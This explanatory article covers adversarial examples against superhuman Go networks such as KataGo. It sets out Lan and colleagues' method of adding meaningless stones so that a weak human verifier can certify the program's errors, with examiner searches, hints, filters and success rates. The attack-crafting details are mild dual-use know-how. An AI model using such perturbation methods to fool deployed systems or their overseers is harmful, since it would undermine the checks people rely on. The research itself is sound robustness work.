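# Certifying adversarial examples against a superhuman system with a weaker verifier

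## The problem of judging a system stronger than its judges

An adversarial example is an altered input that keeps the meaning of the original but causes a machine-learning system to make an error it did not make on the original. Researchers have found such inputs for image classifiers, text-processing programs and game-playing programs. The system under attack is called the *target*. Adversarial examples matter for security, and they also show where a system is weaker than its average performance suggests.

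Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat. An attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the altered picture $x'$ satisfies $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ at every pixel $i$ of the original $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, people can't tell the two pictures apart. Because pixel values vary almost continuously, the attacker can calculate how the classifier's score for "cat" changes as each pixel gets lighter or darker, then shift every pixel at once in the direction that lowers the score. Thousands of these invisible changes add up, and the classifier labels the picture as something else.

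Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attack on a program that processes text swaps whole words. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing "This movie had terrible acting" to "This movie had awful acting". If a program that sorts film reviews labels the first sentence unfavourable and the second favourable, the second is an adversarial example. Anybody can see the change, but it counts as fair because people who know English agree that the two words mean the same thing in this sentence.

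Both cases rely on human judgment twice. Somebody has to confirm that the alteration preserved the meaning, and somebody has to know the right answer to call the new one wrong. With images and text this takes almost no effort, since nearly everyone can recognise a cat or a bad review. Lan and colleagues describe humans in these fields as oracles, meaning that experimenters take their answers as correct.

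### Where human judgement gives out

Human judgment becomes unreliable once the target is better at the task than any person available to judge it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argue that people's judgments of a superhuman system's decisions are a poor substitute for "ground truth", the right answer whether or not anyone knows it. Their main case is chess, where people can easily tell whether a program won its game but often cannot tell whether its twentieth move was good.

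The result of a game says little about the quality of individual moves. A game of Go, the board game in which Lan and colleagues posed the problem, lasts about 300 moves and has one winner. If the program loses from a winning position, at least one of its later moves was a mistake, but the score doesn't show which one. If it wins, it may still have made mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. Fluri and colleagues note that attackers have beaten Go programs over whole games with simple strategies designed to beat them. The final score is enough to confirm that such an attack worked, but not that a particular move in the middle of a game was bad.

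An ordinary player also cannot settle the question by marking the moves he dislikes in the game record. A much stronger program will play many moves that he dislikes but that are right. Even professionals often learn new strategies from Go programs, according to Lan and colleagues. When a weaker player disagrees with a stronger one, the most likely explanation is that the weaker player has missed something.

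"Superhuman" describes a program's results over many games, so a superhuman program can still go badly wrong in a rare position. Fluri and colleagues found such an error in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a rook move for Black. It estimated Black's winning chances at 68% before the move and 0% after it, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A modest player can follow a forced mate once somebody lays it out on the board.

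In 2023 Fluri and colleagues could find few applications beyond games for studying superhuman systems. By 2026 the problem of judging such systems had reached mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that two AI models flagged doubtful problems, which mathematicians then rechecked. It also reports that in September Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated, since AI systems had solved every problem in it at least once. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann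 Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has roughly 17 million lines of code, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and no person could check it by reading.

Go is still convenient for studying the problem because its rules are short, the best programs are far stronger than human players, and every position has a right answer in principle, even when nobody knows it.

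### Go, and the programs that play it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which survives as long as it has at least one empty point next to it. When the opponent fills the last of those points, the whole group is removed from the board. Players call a group dead when its owner can no longer prevent its capture, and to "kill" a group is to bring it into that state, sometimes many moves before the stones are removed.

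Players capture stones to help them control more of the board than their opponent. An empty area that a player has securely surrounded is that player's territory. A player who kills a large group therefore both removes the opponent's stones and gains the area they occupied.

A player may also pass, giving up the turn without placing a stone. The game normally ends when both players pass because neither has anything left to gain. Passing is also a natural benchmark for wasted moves. A stone that White places deep inside territory Black holds securely will usually help White no more than a pass would, and most players can see this at a glance. Attackers can add such stones to change a Go position without changing its value.

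These programs descend from AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn board games by playing against itself. KataGo, a widely used open-source Go program, is one of them. Each uses a neural network that takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The *value* is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible next move, and a high probability amounts to a strong recommendation. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work by AlphaZero's developers in which a network of this kind reached the level of a human professional even when it picked moves without lookahead.

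A tree search adds the lookahead. It starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. In each step, or *simulation*, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and carries the resulting value back up the path to revise its estimates of the moves that led to it. A rule known as PUCT decides which branch to follow. In its usual form, the program at position $s$ picks the move $a$ with the highest total of

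$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for that move. $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ counts those that tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well, while the right-hand term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried.

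More simulations make the program stronger but slower. With unlimited simulations, it would examine every possible continuation and always find the best move, and in this sense a Go position has a right answer. Real programs stop long before that, but according to Lan and colleagues, some of the best are superhuman with only 50 simulations per move.

Under this formula, a search can also miss a good move altogether. If two moves have the same $Q$ and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.001, the search keeps choosing the first until $0.9/(1+N)$ drops below 0.001. It therefore first tries the second move after about 900 simulations, and a program that stops at 50 never tries it, however good it is. Real programs differ in their details but share this dependence on the policy. An attacker who can push the policy's probability for the right move close to zero has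 a fair chance of defeating a short search as well.

### Finding an error and certifying one

Lan and colleagues did this to KataGo, starting with a position from a game that AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, had played against itself. With Black to move, KataGo at 50 simulations chose E1, which kills a group of white stones. The attack then added two stones, one at B19 on the top edge of the board and one at P1 on the bottom edge. E1 was still the best move, but KataGo now played E11, which rescues four black stones and gives up far more territory than it saves. After the attack, the policy's probability for E1 was so low that 50 simulations were not enough to show the move's value.

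A case like this involves three parties. The target is KataGo at 50 simulations. The *verifier* judges whether an example is valid, and here is a human amateur whom the target would easily beat. The *examiner* is a strong program whose estimates stand in for the unknown right answer during an automated search for examples. A person could not do this job because the search covers far too many positions. Lan and colleagues define these roles formally, and their central requirement is that the verifier must be able to confirm both that the alteration is fair and that the target has made a mistake.

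Finding the error took a lot of computation. An average game in the experiments offered about 600,000 altered positions to consider, even after unsuitable ones were excluded. In the search for bad moves by KataGo at 50 simulations, with up to two stones added, the attack called the target about 90,000 times and the examiner about 42,000 times on average. No amateur could have done this by hand, and nothing on the board would have suggested trying stones at B19 and P1, each at least eight lines away from both of the moves at issue.

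Certifying the error requires much less of the verifier. To certify an example is to confirm it on evidence that the verifier can follow himself. He checks whether either of the two added stones threatens anything, protects anything or gains any ground. Then somebody shows him E1 and E11 side by side, and he compares them. One move kills a group of white stones and takes the ground they stand on, while the other saves four stones. He does not have to search the 150 or so moves open to a player in a typical position, or say who is ahead on the whole board. A player who would lose every game to KataGo can still see which of the two moves is worth more.

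Lan and colleagues make this possible by supplying the correct move as a *hint*, extra evidence that makes the check easier. Obtaining it takes no extra work, because it is the move the target chose before the alteration. They report that, for most of the examples, people who see this move can tell immediately that it matters more than the move the target switched to. Without the hint, the same people might well be unsure that the new move was bad.

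The examiner proposes candidates that are likely to pass a check by a much weaker verifier. Its evaluation could not serve as the certificate, because the examiner is also a superhuman program with the same kind of network inside it. A verifier who relied on that evaluation would again be trusting a system he cannot check.

A weak verifier cannot certify some real errors. Developers of Go programs have long collected "blind spots", positions in which the policy gives the best move a probability of almost zero. Many come from *tesuji* problems, puzzles whose solution is a single brilliant move. The program is wrong in these positions and a strong player can prove it, yet Lan and colleagues don't count them as adversarial examples, because the program's losing choice still looks reasonable to an amateur who already knows the answer. A weak verifier can therefore certify only errors whose refutation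 is short and plain, so a failure to certify an error is poor evidence that the target played correctly.

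## What makes an adversarial example valid when nobody knows the right answer

The definition by Lan and colleagues starts from a position $s$, a target, and a verifier much weaker than the target. An altered position $s'$ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. $s'$ is very close to $s$, counted in changes made.
2. $s'$ means the same as $s$, and the verifier can confirm this.
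3. The target is right on $s$ and wrong on $s'$, and the verifier can confirm this too.

Requiring the target to be right on $s$ excludes weaknesses that Go players already knew about. For instance, Go programs have often misread ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. Programs make this mistake in ordinary positions that nobody has altered. Lan and colleagues wanted errors caused by altering positions that the program handles well.

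### Why a small change can still alter the meaning

Definitions of adversarial examples for images usually leave out the verifier. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label for an image $x$, and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label that people would give it. Broadly, an adversarial example is any image $x^*$ with $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$, but applying that definition means asking people about every candidate. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the usual shortcut, which drops $\mathcal{O}$ and requires only that the classifier's label changes, $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, while the image stays within a fixed distance of the original, $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$. The shortcut assumes that no change within that distance alters what a person sees.

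Their experiments showed that this assumption could fail even for handwritten digits. They searched for small changes to images from MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images, that would make a person see a different digit. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. They showed a mixture of altered and unaltered digits to 40 people, and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated search succeeded on 37% of the images. One of the researchers, editing the digits by hand under the same limit, succeeded on 88%.

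One classifier of the time had a mathematical proof that it would label 87% of the test images correctly under any change within that limit. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the correct label stayed the same. The classifier agreed with people on only 63% of the digits altered by automated search and 12% of those altered by hand. It often kept the old label after the digit had become a different one, which looks like robustness under the shortcut definition.

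Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure good enough to solve the problem is as hard as the original task. Suppose somebody had a distance under which any two images of the same digit were closer together than images of different digits. They could then classify every new image correctly by storing one labelled image of each digit and using the label of the nearest one. The same reasoning suggests that nobody can define a distance that guarantees nearby Go positions have the same value, since that would require knowing the values.

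Two Go positions can differ by only one stone and still differ in meaning. In the main example used by Lan and colleagues, an attacker who adds a single black stone at E1 kills a group of white stones and gives Black a large gain. Sameness of meaning therefore has to be a separate condition.

### Building the altered position

Lan and colleagues describe a position by the list of moves that led to it, $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$. The attacker appends two more moves, $b_0$ and $b_1$. Players alternate, so if it was Black's turn, Black makes move $b_0$ and White makes move $b_1$, and then it is Black's turn again. In a one-stone attack, one of the appended moves is a pass. In a two-stone attack, neither move is a pass, so the board gains one black stone and one white stone. The attacker can't swap or shift existing stones, because Go has no equivalent of replacing a word with a synonym.

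This takes care of closeness. To test whether the meaning is the same, Lan and colleagues use the examiner's estimate $V(s)$ of the chance that the player to move will win. Their examiner was KataGo with a search of 800 simulations per position. The altered position must have the same player to move, and it must satisfy

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eq}} = 0.1.$$

If Black had a 60% chance of winning before the alteration, he must have between 50% and 70% after it.

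An amateur can't check that inequality by looking at the board, because in a complicated game he may not know who is ahead. Two important stones can also satisfy it. If the added black stone raises Black's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and the added white stone brings it back down to 60%, the total change is zero, but a person could only see this by weighing one large gain against another.

Lan and colleagues therefore test each stone separately. Let $F(s,a)$ be the position after one player makes the move $a$ and the other player passes, so that the turn stays with the same player as before. The move $a$ is *meaningless* if

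$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}.$$

Adding the stone must change the estimated win rate about as little as passing would. In the imagined case, the black stone fails this test because it alone gains 20 percentage points. A one-stone attack needs no separate test, because its other move is already a pass and the two inequalities are equivalent. The verifier can therefore judge each stone separately, without evaluating the whole board.

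In the Go experiments, the stones also had to lie in settled territory, where people can dismiss them quickly. KataGo's network has an extra output that predicts the eventual owner of each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The attack considered only points where this prediction was at most −0.8 or at least 0.8.

The territory rule, which requires the added stones to be easy to dismiss, excludes some errors that the examiner would have accepted. Lan and colleagues ran their attack on four sets of games with and without the rule, against KataGo's network playing without search. They counted a game as a success if they found a valid example anywhere in it. When they looked for bad moves under a strict threshold with the rule in place, two added stones were enough in 80% to 100% of games, depending on the set. Without the rule, two stones were enough in every game in all four sets.

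The test still accepts a few awkward stones because it measures win rate, not points. A player who is far ahead can capture another stone without becoming noticeably more likely to win. In one published example, the attack added a white stone at J3 that can capture a black stone at J2. The stone counts as meaningless because the gain is too small to affect who wins, but the amateurs who judged the examples could confirm this only by working out both sides' territory.

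### Showing that the target is wrong

A Go network gives a win rate and a recommended move, and Lan and colleagues define a separate attack on each. In a *value attack* the target's estimated win rate has to go wrong. With a small $v$ for the target's estimate and a capital $V$ for the examiner's, the criteria are

$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad\text{and}\quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}.$$

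The tolerance $\eta_{\text{correct}}$ was 0.15. The size of the error, $\eta_{\text{adv}}$, was 0.5 in some experiments and 0.7 in others. Two win rates that differ by more than 0.5 can't both favour the same player, so even at the lower setting the target and the examiner disagree about who is winning.

The verifier can check a value attack without knowing who is winning. Once he has confirmed that the added stones are meaningless, he knows that the two positions should have nearly the same win rate, and he can compare the target's estimates for both. The thresholds guarantee a visible gap of at least $0.5 - 0.1 - 0.15 = 0.25$ between them, because the target's estimate for $s'$ is at least 0.5 from the examiner's, the examiner's estimates for the two positions differ by at most 0.1, and the target's estimate for $s$ is at most 0.15 from the examiner's. The gap is often much larger. In one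 amateur game, a single added stone changed the target's estimate by more than 0.9.

He can establish slightly less this way than the third condition requires. Two very different win rates for equivalent positions can't both be right, but the comparison does not show which one is wrong. The claim that the target was right before the alteration and wrong after it still depends on the examiner.

In a *policy attack* the target has to choose a bad move. It isn't enough for the choice to change, because many positions have several good moves. Let $a$ be the target's choice in the original position and $a'$ its choice in the altered one, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the examiner's estimate of the player's winning chances if he plays $a$ in $s$. The criteria are

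$$|Q(s,a) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The original choice must keep nearly all of the player's winning chances, and the new one must lose most of them. The search skips positions where $V(s)$ is below $\eta_{\text{adv}}$, because a player with a 30% chance of winning, for example, can't lose 50 percentage points.

These two inequalities can both hold even if the added stones changed which move is best. A new stone might spoil $a$, the target's original choice, while leaving some third move as good as $a$ was. The overall win rate would then stay the same, but $a$ would mislead a verifier who received it as a hint.

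Lan and colleagues close the gap with two further restrictions:

$$|Q(s',a) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}} \quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s,a') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The original move must still be good after the alteration, and the new move must already have been bad before it. With $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ at 0.5, the four requirements together limit how far each move may fall short of the position's estimated win rate, in percentage points:

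| | In the original position | In the altered position |
|---|---|---|
| Target's original move | at most 15 | at most 10 |
| Target's new move | at least 50 | at least 50 |

(The pseudocode in their appendix is slightly looser and allows 15 points in the top right cell.) The verifier now only has to compare two named moves, and the answer is the same on both boards.

Lan and colleagues chose the tolerances $\eta_{\text{eq}}$ and $\eta_{\text{correct}}$ by trying several values and keeping the pair whose results people found easier to understand. The rules of Go don't determine these values, and different ones would have admitted a different set of examples.

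In their main illustration, adding stones at B19 and P1 made KataGo switch from E1 to E11. Because this is a two-stone policy attack, each stone must separately pass the test for a meaningless move, and the altered position must stay within 10 points of the original. On both the original and altered boards, E1 must be a good move and E11 a blunder.

That last requirement makes the amateur's job easier. He can compare E1 with E11 on the original board, which came from a real game. Then he only has to check that B19 and P1 don't affect either move. The target chose wrongly if Black had a much better move available, so the amateur doesn't need to know that E11 lowers Black's chances by 50 points, or whether it loses the game.

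### Is the altered position a fair test?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) objects that the altered positions are unrealistic. A Go network receives recent moves as well as the current board. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, takes in 17 grids of zeros and ones that include the stones on the board in each of the latest eight positions. The history in the altered input therefore implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. This is true of every attack of this kind, because $b_0$ always belongs to the player about to move and is either a pass or a wasted stone.

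Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can force his opponent to play a particular move has much easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign or play the worst move on the board. In their own work, the attacker is an ordinary opponent who can only place stones or pass on his turn. He may study a copy of the target's network beforehand, but he can't alter the game record.

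The method of Lan and colleagues does fail on these grounds as an account of how somebody might beat KataGo. They concede part of this, listing as a limitation that they could find bad positions but had no systematic way to steer a game into them. But the conference version of their paper asks whether superhuman programs learn basic knowledge that applies to "any legal state", and it offers the attack as a benchmark of generalization rather than a way to win games. They argue that a program that generalized well enough would find a decent move in any position, as people do.

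The odd history matters less for that purpose. Under the rules of Go, past moves matter only because players may not repeat an earlier position. Otherwise, the best move depends only on the stones and whose turn it is. Even if Black wasted his last turn, a program should still play E1 rather than E11. The objection does limit what we can infer from the error about KataGo's ordinary games, where neither player is likely to place a stone at B19 for no reason.

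A wasted move might mislead a network because the network may have learned to treat recent moves as good ones. David Wu, who created KataGo, explains that in training, a tree search much stronger than the bare network chose those moves, so the network can predict better by assuming they are good. Wu's explanation was quoted in *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, a 2025 thread on a chess-programming forum, after Hoffmann asked why such networks receive the move history at all.

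He gives the example of a corridor with a lever at each end, one good and one bad. A network may be unable to tell which is which. But if a bot that searched far enough ahead to reach both levers has just stepped to the left, the left lever is probably the good one. The same kind of inference could explain the mistake at E11. If a strong player has just used a turn to place a stone at the edge, presumably nothing at E1 was urgent.

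Chess offers a small piece of supporting evidence. In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) gave Leela Chess Zero the same position with and without the preceding moves. Black had just moved a knight to where it protected a particular square. The network's probability for moving a bishop to that square was 19.3% with the history and 0.31% with only the board. After a different knight move, which did not protect the square, the probability was close to zero either way. Cooke tried only a few positions from one opening, and another forum member objected that the comparison was unfair because Leela had always trained with the history.

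Lan and colleagues found the same dependence when they looked through their examples. Many of the policy attacks worked because the target relied too heavily on the last move. In the main illustration, with the same stones on the board, including the two that the attacker added, KataGo's network picks E1 even without a search if the input shows White's stone at E3 as the most recent move.

This suggested a simple remedy. For each position $s$ they built a second version $\bar{s}$, with the same stones but with the list of moves rearranged so that a different move came last. Whenever the rearranged list was legal, they averaged the network's two policies:

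$$p_r(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(a \mid s) + p(a \mid \bar{s})\big).$$

They tested this on KataGo's network without search, averaging its evaluations of each position in two orders. One-stone policy attacks succeeded in 11 of 19 games (58%), down from 16 (84%) without averaging. Two-stone attacks succeeded in 17 games (89%), down from all 19, but that difference is too small to mean much. Against KataGo with a 25-simulation search and no averaging, the attacks succeeded in 79% and 100% of the same games, so averaging protected the network at least as well as a short search did.

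The one-stone result gives Wang and colleagues some support, because it suggests that part of the attack works through the history rather than the stones. It is hard to say how large that part is, because the averaged policy still gives half its weight to the order the attacker chose, and both lists contain the attacker's moves. A cleaner test would show the original and altered boards to a network trained without any history and check whether it still abandons E1.

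## Automatic checking by a stronger search

A person can't judge so many altered positions, so in Lan and colleagues' method the examiner searches for examples and the human verifier sees only the results. They used KataGo as the examiner, with its 40-block network (a block is a group of layers) and 800 simulations, because it was the strongest program in their experiments. It won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, another open-source program, when both used 800 simulations.

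KataGo was also one of the targets, running with a much shorter search or none. The method therefore assumes that a longer search gives better judgments, even from the same kind of network.

### Why a longer search can correct its own network

A network's estimate for a position may be wrong even when its estimates for positions a few moves later are right. Suppose Black can capture a large group in five moves. The network's estimate may not reflect this at first, but it will be accurate once the stones are off the board. A search that reaches that point uses the later estimate to improve the first one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the same effect in chess, where a search may find a strong reply to a promising move, or show that a less obvious move leads to good positions.

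Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how often search repairs such mistakes, using chess puzzles with known solutions. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network of Leela Chess Zero had the right move on top at an intermediate layer but chose a wrong one in its final output. Then they let the engine search:

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
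|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with the right first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

Search rarely replaced a correct move with a wrong one. On another 23,601 puzzles, which the network solved without search, the engine kept the right move at least 99.98% of the time at every setting.

These puzzles suit a search unusually well. Each has one clearly winning line, and Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the network strongly favoured each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. After the search tried the first move, the network could guide it through the rest. A search would probably do worse where the network misjudges several moves in a row.

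More search also doesn't always win more games. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested a version of Leela that starts without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 35% of games when searching 800 positions per move, but 25% when searching 20,000. A standard search assumes strong replies, but a player who starts without a queen needs the opponent to make mistakes. This matters less for certifying errors, because an examiner needs the value of a position under good play.

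### Giving the examiner a hint

A longer search can still repeat the target's mistake if its policy is wrong enough about the altered position. In the earlier calculation, the search first tried a move with a policy probability of 0.001 after about 900 simulations, so an examiner with 800 simulations would miss that move too.

Lan and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the examiner a hint, which is the move $a^*$ that it judged best in the original position. They make it evaluate the altered position after that move, written $\mathcal{T}(s',a^*)$, and replace its estimate with

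$$V(s') \leftarrow \max\big(V(s'),\; 1 - V(\mathcal{T}(s',a^*))\big).$$

The subtraction is there because the turn has passed to the opponent, so $V(\mathcal{T}(s',a^*))$ is the opponent's chance of winning.

Suppose the examiner gives Black an 80% chance of winning in the original position, with E1 as his best move. In the altered position, its search never tries E1, and it estimates Black's chance at 25%. After E1 is played, it gives White a 22% chance, which leaves Black with 78%. The formula keeps the larger of the two estimates for the altered position, 78%.

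Taking the maximum makes sense because Black can choose E1, so his position is worth at least as much as E1 gives him. If the added stones had spoiled E1, the second number would have been low and the maximum would have been the first. The examiner can also receive several hints, including whole sequences of moves that were reasonable in the original position.

The hint makes it possible for a program to examine itself. Without it, $v(s')$ and $V(s')$ would be roughly equal, because both would come from the same program with the same number of simulations, and no error would show. In the example, both would be 0.25. The attack would also reject the altered position, because its win rate would appear to have fallen by 55 points. With the hint, which is a move the program found in the original position, the examiner's estimate rises to 0.78 while the target's stays at 0.25. The gap of 0.53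 is large enough to count as an error.

### When network and search share a blind spot

The hint fixes searches that never try the right move, but it may not help when the network misjudges the positions that follow that move. A search averages the network's values, so if those values are wrong throughout a branch, a longer search of that branch includes more of these wrong values in its average.

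The longer search does sometimes overcome the bad value estimates. KataGo Books, a site of opening analysis produced with KataGo, describes a variation in which KataGo has "some value blindness" during live analysis. The algorithm that expands the book corrected the error.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training data on 8,648 chess puzzles, and it missed the solution in 49. The search typically stopped after about 860 positions. In most of the 49, the network rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search spent little time there. Stockfish, a separate chess engine, confirmed that the solution won in every case. A hint would have forced a full search of the position after the right move, which might have solved some of the 49, but only where the fuller search overturned the network's first estimate.

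In Go, more search reduced one of KataGo's weaknesses but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker still won 72% of its games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which is 12,500 times the budget of Lan and colleagues' examiner. KataGo's later training included defences against such attacks. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, a retrained attacker still beat one of the later versions in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in 27% when it used 65,536.

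If the target and examiner both misjudge such a group, their evaluations agree and the attack records no error. The hint can't help if the examiner overrates the position, because taking a maximum can raise an estimate but never lower it. Using a different program as the examiner may not help much either. An experienced Go player commented under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that all current neural-network programs share the same "massive misevaluations" in these positions. That is one player's observation, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their attack also worked on other Go programs without retraining.

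As a precaution, Lan and colleagues dropped every original position where the evaluations from the examiner's network alone and from its 800-simulation search differed by more than 0.1. This removes positions that are visibly hard for the examiner, but it can't detect an error shared by the network and the search.

### Searching a whole game

Running the examiner on all of the roughly 600,000 altered positions in an average game would take $600{,}000 \times 800$, or 480 million, network evaluations. The algorithm avoids most of them. For a two-stone value attack, it works as follows:

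1. Start at the last position of the game and move backwards. Skip any position where the target's estimate is already more than 0.15 from the examiner's.
2. Use the examiner to list the meaningless moves for each colour.
3. Add one stone of each colour from these lists and run the target on the result. Repeat for every pair.
4. Discard the altered position unless the target's new estimate is far from the examiner's estimate for the original.
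5. Run the examiner on what remains and test the full definition. Stop at the first success.

The attack tries one stone first, and tries two only if that fails. The published two-stone success rates therefore include games in which one stone was enough.

Moving backwards saves work in step 2. If a stone would gain territory late in the game, the same ground was probably still open one move earlier, so the stone would have gained something then too. Lan and colleagues prove this under some assumptions. Let $s_t$ be a position, $s_t^{+}$ the same position with an extra black stone, and $V_B$ Black's chance of winning. The stone is meaningful at $s_t$ if $V_B(s_t^{+}) > V_B(s_t)$. Assume that the order in which players placed the stones doesn't matter, that an extra stone never hurts its owner, and that the move leading from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ was the best one with or without the extra stone.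 Playing the best move leaves the value unchanged, so

$$V_B(s_{t-1}^{+}) = V_B(s_t^{+}) > V_B(s_t) = V_B(s_{t-1}),$$

and the stone was already meaningful at $s_{t-1}$.

Real players don't always choose the best move. If White's last move weakened his own group, a black stone that now captures it may have been worthless one move earlier. Discarding that stone for the rest of the backward pass could make the attack miss an example.

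The pseudocode describes a more careful procedure that makes a quick estimate for every move and runs the full examiner only when that estimate contradicts the move's stored label. But every move starts out labelled as meaningless, so a stone that the quick estimate wrongly accepts never gets its own full search.

### The filter

Step 4 saves far more computation. Computing $V(s')$ takes the most work, because it requires 800 simulations for each altered position. The examiner has to compute $V(s)$ only once for each original position, and when the target is a network without search, $v(s')$ takes a single evaluation. Lan and colleagues therefore derived a test that uses only $V(s)$ and $v(s')$.

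Start with the difference between them, and add and subtract $V(s')$:

$$|v(s') - V(s)| = \big|\,(v(s') - V(s')) - (V(s) - V(s'))\,\big|.$$

The size of a difference is never less than the difference of the sizes, so

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge |v(s') - V(s')| - |V(s) - V(s')|.$$

In a valid example, the first term on the right is at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$, because the target must be badly wrong. The second is at most $\eta_{\text{eq}}$, because the position must keep its meaning. Therefore

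$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}} - \eta_{\text{eq}}.$$

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, every valid example has a target estimate at least 0.4 away from $V(s)$, so the algorithm can discard any candidate with a closer estimate without losing valid examples.

Suppose $V(s) = 0.82$ and $V(s') = 0.79$, and the target was right on the original. The meaning has hardly changed, since the two win rates differ by 0.03. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the target's estimate for the altered position:

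| Target's estimate $v(s')$ | Distance from $V(s)$ | Filter (0.4) | Distance from $V(s')$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.62 | passes | 0.59 | valid example |
| 0.35 | 0.47 | passes | 0.44 | fails, below 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | stops here | not computed | discarded |

The middle row shows why passing the filter isn't enough. Its estimate of 0.35 is far enough from the original win rate to justify a full check, but the full check finds that the target's error is too small.

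For policy attacks, the quick test checks whether the target's new move would already have been a blunder on the original board. The definition requires this, so here too the filter discards no valid examples. The examiner can reuse its evaluation of a move on the original board whenever another pair of stones leads the target to the same move.

Lan and colleagues report that the filter for value attacks removes more than 99% of altered positions. They calculate the speed-up over brute force from the number of target calls $n_t$, the number of examiner calls $n_e$ and the examiner's simulations $m$:

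$$\frac{n_t \times m}{n_t + n_e \times m}.$$

The top line is the cost of running the examiner on every position that the target evaluated. In the hardest policy attacks on KataGo's network, with $\eta_{\text{adv}} = 0.7$, the averages were 231,895 target calls and 707 examiner calls. The speed-up was

$$\frac{231{,}895 \times 800}{231{,}895 + 707 \times 800} = \frac{185{,}516{,}000}{797{,}495} \approx 232.6,$$

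which matches the published figure of 232.

Most of that saving disappears when the target also searches. Policy attacks on KataGo at 50 simulations make about 90,000 target calls and 42,000 examiner calls, so the same formula gives only about a twofold speed-up. The examiner alone needs about 33 million network evaluations per game.

### How often the attack succeeded

Lan and colleagues attacked four open-source programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. They used 99 games from five sources: 19 that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and 20 each from AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master (another DeepMind program), AlphaGo Master against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments. In the main comparison, each target was a network without search. The table gives the percentage of games with at least one valid example, first with one added stone and then with up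 to two:

| Target | Value error of 0.5 | Value error of 0.7 | Bad move, loss of 0.5 | Bad move, loss of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

A whole game counts toward these rates if the attack finds one failure in it, so the rates don't mean that the networks usually fail on altered positions. Finding a failure often took tens of thousands of attempts, but the attack on CGI's value output needed only about 40 target calls per game.

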